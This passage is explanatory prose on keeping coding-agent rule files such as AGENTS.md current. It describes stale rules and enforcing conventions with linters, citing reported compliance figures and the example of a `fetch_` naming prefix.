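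Rules that name a particular component, folder or tool are probably the most likely to become outdated, because routine code changes can invalidate them. McMillan's experiment suggests that an outdated rule could do real harm, since agents often added the marker even though the existing code contained no examples of it. If a team switched its network functions from `fetch_` to `load_` but left the old rule in the file, an agent might keep using `fetch_` despite every recent example. Teams can catch some of these errors by storing a fingerprint of the code that a rule describes and using a program to flag the rule for review when the code no longer matches.

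When a program can check a convention, the team doesn't have to rely on the agent to remember it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports that ContextCov, a system that turns AGENTS.md rules into automatic checks, reached 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. A linter is especially useful in long sessions because its checks stay equally strict throughout. Voria and colleagues tentatively suggest automatic enforcement for workflow rules too, such as the format of commit messages.

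For the `fetch_` convention, a linter could flag any function that calls the network library directly and lacks the prefix. It would miss functions that reach the network through another function unless it also traced those calls. It might also flag borderline cases, such as a function that usually returns a saved copy. The linter should block the change only in clear cases and otherwise give a warning so that a person can decide. The linter also needs testing, since more than a quarter of the checking programs Voria and colleagues inspected were wrong.

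A linter rule that matches the box icon to archiving and the bin icon to deleting covers only those two actions. If a colleague asks for a button that hides a record from only one user, the team has to choose an icon before anyone can add it to the file or the linter.
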